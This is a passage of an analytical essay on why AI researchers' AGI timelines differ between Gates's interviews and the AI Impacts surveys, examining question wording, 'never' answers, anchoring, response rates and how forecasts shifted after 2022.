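Other respondents, chosen at random, got questions about jobs. They first estimated when machines could take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. They got the question about "full automation of labor" only after making these estimates. The term meant the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

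AI Impacts had not analysed these answers when it published the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later reported the result, an even chance by 2164. That is about a century after the equivalent date for HLMI. There was a similar gap in the 2016 survey that Gates showed at Stanford (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*) and again in the 2023 survey.

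| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

This is odd, because jobs consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job would be left. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the two groups simply held different views.

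Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. People may have pictured physical work when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks. They may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instructions. Working through particular jobs, including the hardest one they could think of, may also have made full automation seem further away.

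The assumption about science seems too weak to add a century by itself, since respondents would have to think a severe disruption very likely. The other possibilities are all plausible, and the published results don't distinguish between them.

### Did Gates ask about tasks or jobs?

Gates asked about systems with the cognitive capabilities to replace all current human jobs, which sounds more like full automation than HLMI. If full automation is the right comparison, most of the disagreement disappears, because the survey's forecast of 142 years and the median interviewee's answer both fall in the 50-to-200-year band.

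Gates's examples, a "CEO AI" and a "scientist AI", may have strengthened the effect. When respondents to the 2023 survey named a job that would be among the last to be automated, management and the sciences were both among the five most common categories. Interviewees who heard Gates's examples were probably already thinking about jobs that are hard to automate.

Taken literally, Gates's definition is easier to meet than either of the survey's, because it covers only cognitive abilities and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people. Interviewees who applied it strictly should have given earlier dates than the survey respondents. If the wording explains why they gave later ones, it does so because mentioning the replacement of jobs changes how people think about the question.

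Forecasters in a tournament held later in 2022 also gave very different timelines depending on how AGI was defined. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, expected "advanced AI" by 2060, and that experts (some of them from fields other than AI) expected it by 2046. The organisers defined advanced AI by four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an Atari game. In a follow-up survey, they asked about AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labour, or transform the economy as much. The superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance by 2070, and the experts 25%. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a system could pass the four tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

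### A date is not a probability

Gates didn't ask for probabilities, so the date an interviewee gave may not have been the date by which they thought general AI was 50% likely. The AI Impacts survey also averaged respondents' full probability curves, so people who expected high-level machine intelligence in 60 years still contributed some probability to its arriving within 30.

To check how much of the difference the averaging could explain, we can treat the interviews as survey answers. Suppose all 23 people who ever said "under 50 years" were certain that AGI would arrive within 37 years, the assumption most favorable to short timelines, and the 21 who said only "never" gave it no chance. For the average of all 93 people who answered to reach 50%, the other 49 would have to give AGI a 48% chance, on average, of arriving within 37 years. But 33 of those 49 had named only horizons beyond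 50 years. Averaging therefore can't explain the whole difference unless many of those people named dates well after the point at which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived.

It is not clear that Gates's interviewees were giving even-odds dates, meaning dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. David Duvenaud first gave his most likely date and then said AGI would probably take 10 or 20 years longer, so his first answer was too early to be an even-odds date. In the tournament's follow-up survey, about 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, but only about 36% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. If Gates's interviewees spoke this loosely, their timelines would have sounded shorter than they were, which would make the gap with the AI Impacts survey harder to explain.

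Even in a written survey, the way a question is asked affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. Both figures are well under 50 years, so this effect can't explain the whole gap.

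### "Never" and the number 50

Gates's interviewees could simply say "never", but survey respondents who thought so had to enter 0% or a number of years. Some respondents in 2023 typed "never" or "infinity" anyway, and Grace and colleagues counted these answers as 100 million years. The survey also told respondents to think about feasibility and assume that science continued, which left them less room than interviewees had to argue that people would see the danger and stop.

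Counting the people who said only "never" explains only part of the gap. Without them, the share who ever gave an answer under 50 years rises to just 32%.

The earlier question about the world in 50 years may also have drawn people's estimates towards that number. Someone who would have said 40 years might have said 60 and moved into the next band. But the same effect would have brought some answers of 150 years closer to 50. Duvenaud also heard the question and still gave estimates of 10 and 20 years.

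Survey respondents who saw 10, 20 and 40 years on the form gave later dates than those who saw no years, which is not the effect one might expect. The 50-year question may still have anchored the interviewees' answers, but no group of interviewees skipped it, so nobody can measure the effect.

### Who replied, and when

Gates recalled that the response rate for the interviews was usually under 5%, and the survey's was more than three times as high. Interviewees also had to agree to an hour's conversation with a stranger, while the survey was a form that took about 15 minutes.

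Seniority probably isn't the reason for the gap. In the interviews, more influential researchers seemed to have shorter timelines, but Grace and colleagues found in the much larger 2016 survey that neither seniority nor citations predicted when people expected HLMI. The 2023 survey had the same result.

Where respondents studied as undergraduates matters more. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else. A different regional mix of respondents could therefore move a forecast by some years.

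The samples could still differ in ways that nobody measured. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that the effect on the results was small, and the invitations didn't mention risk. Gates made no such comparison for the interviews, so who agreed to take part may have affected the answers.

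PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato came out between the two studies. These models surely shortened some people's timelines, but the 2016 survey suggests that the effect was modest, because the expected date for HLMI was 2061 in that survey and 2060 in the 2022 one. If the spring's models had brought the date forward by decades, researchers' estimates must have moved much later between 2016 and early 2022 and then moved back within weeks. The date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The models of spring 2022 would have needed at least as large an effect to bring an even-odds date from more than 50 years away to 37.

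The wording about jobs is the best-supported explanation for the difference, since AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random and the jobs version produced a date in the interviewees' range. The data also show that "never" answers are not enough to explain the difference, and that seniority and new models are unlikely to be main causes. The data cannot separate the effects of the 50-year prompt, the missing probabilities and the low response rate, because all three applied to every interview. A researcher could test the wording directly by giving half of a new sample Gates's question and the other half the HLMI question, on the same form.

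### The seminar audience

The Stanford talk in June provides an informal check, because Gates asked the audience the same question, including the part about jobs, after describing the question about the world in 50 years. The median reply was about 30 years, counting "never" as the longest answer. That is closer to the survey's HLMI forecast than to the interview answers, so the jobs wording doesn't always lead to long timelines.

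Gates had just shown the audience the new models, the Metaculus forecast and the 2016 survey's figure of 45 years, which Gates described as "within many of our lifetimes and coming soon". The audience therefore had an expert estimate to start from. Three people typed "50 years" and another wrote "Not in the next 50 years". The earlier prompt may have influenced these answers, although 50 is also a round number.

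The replies show that half an hour of information might change researchers' answers to this question a lot, at least among those who attend AI seminars. They can't show which part of the talk mattered, or how many in the audience already expected general AI soon when they arrived.

### How forecasts moved after 2022

In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues instead of two. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the one for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Including more venues doesn't seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had much the same opinions as the rest.

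Forecasts for narrower tasks changed little. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents may have become more impressed with AI in general without much changing their forecasts for particular tasks. Some of those forecasts were far too late. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but by October 2026 AI had solved many that had been open for decades.

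AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

Some AI experts surveyed later shared the scepticism of Gates's interviewees. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) drew common objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts and asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with them. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but did not ask when it would arrive, so these percentages don't give a timeline.

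Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check, and some have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, though later sets could be harder.

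A test result doesn't directly show when AI will be able to do every job, and someone can predict next year's scores correctly but misjudge how much they matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

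People who follow AI closely can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, at one point had a median date of around 2031. Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away.
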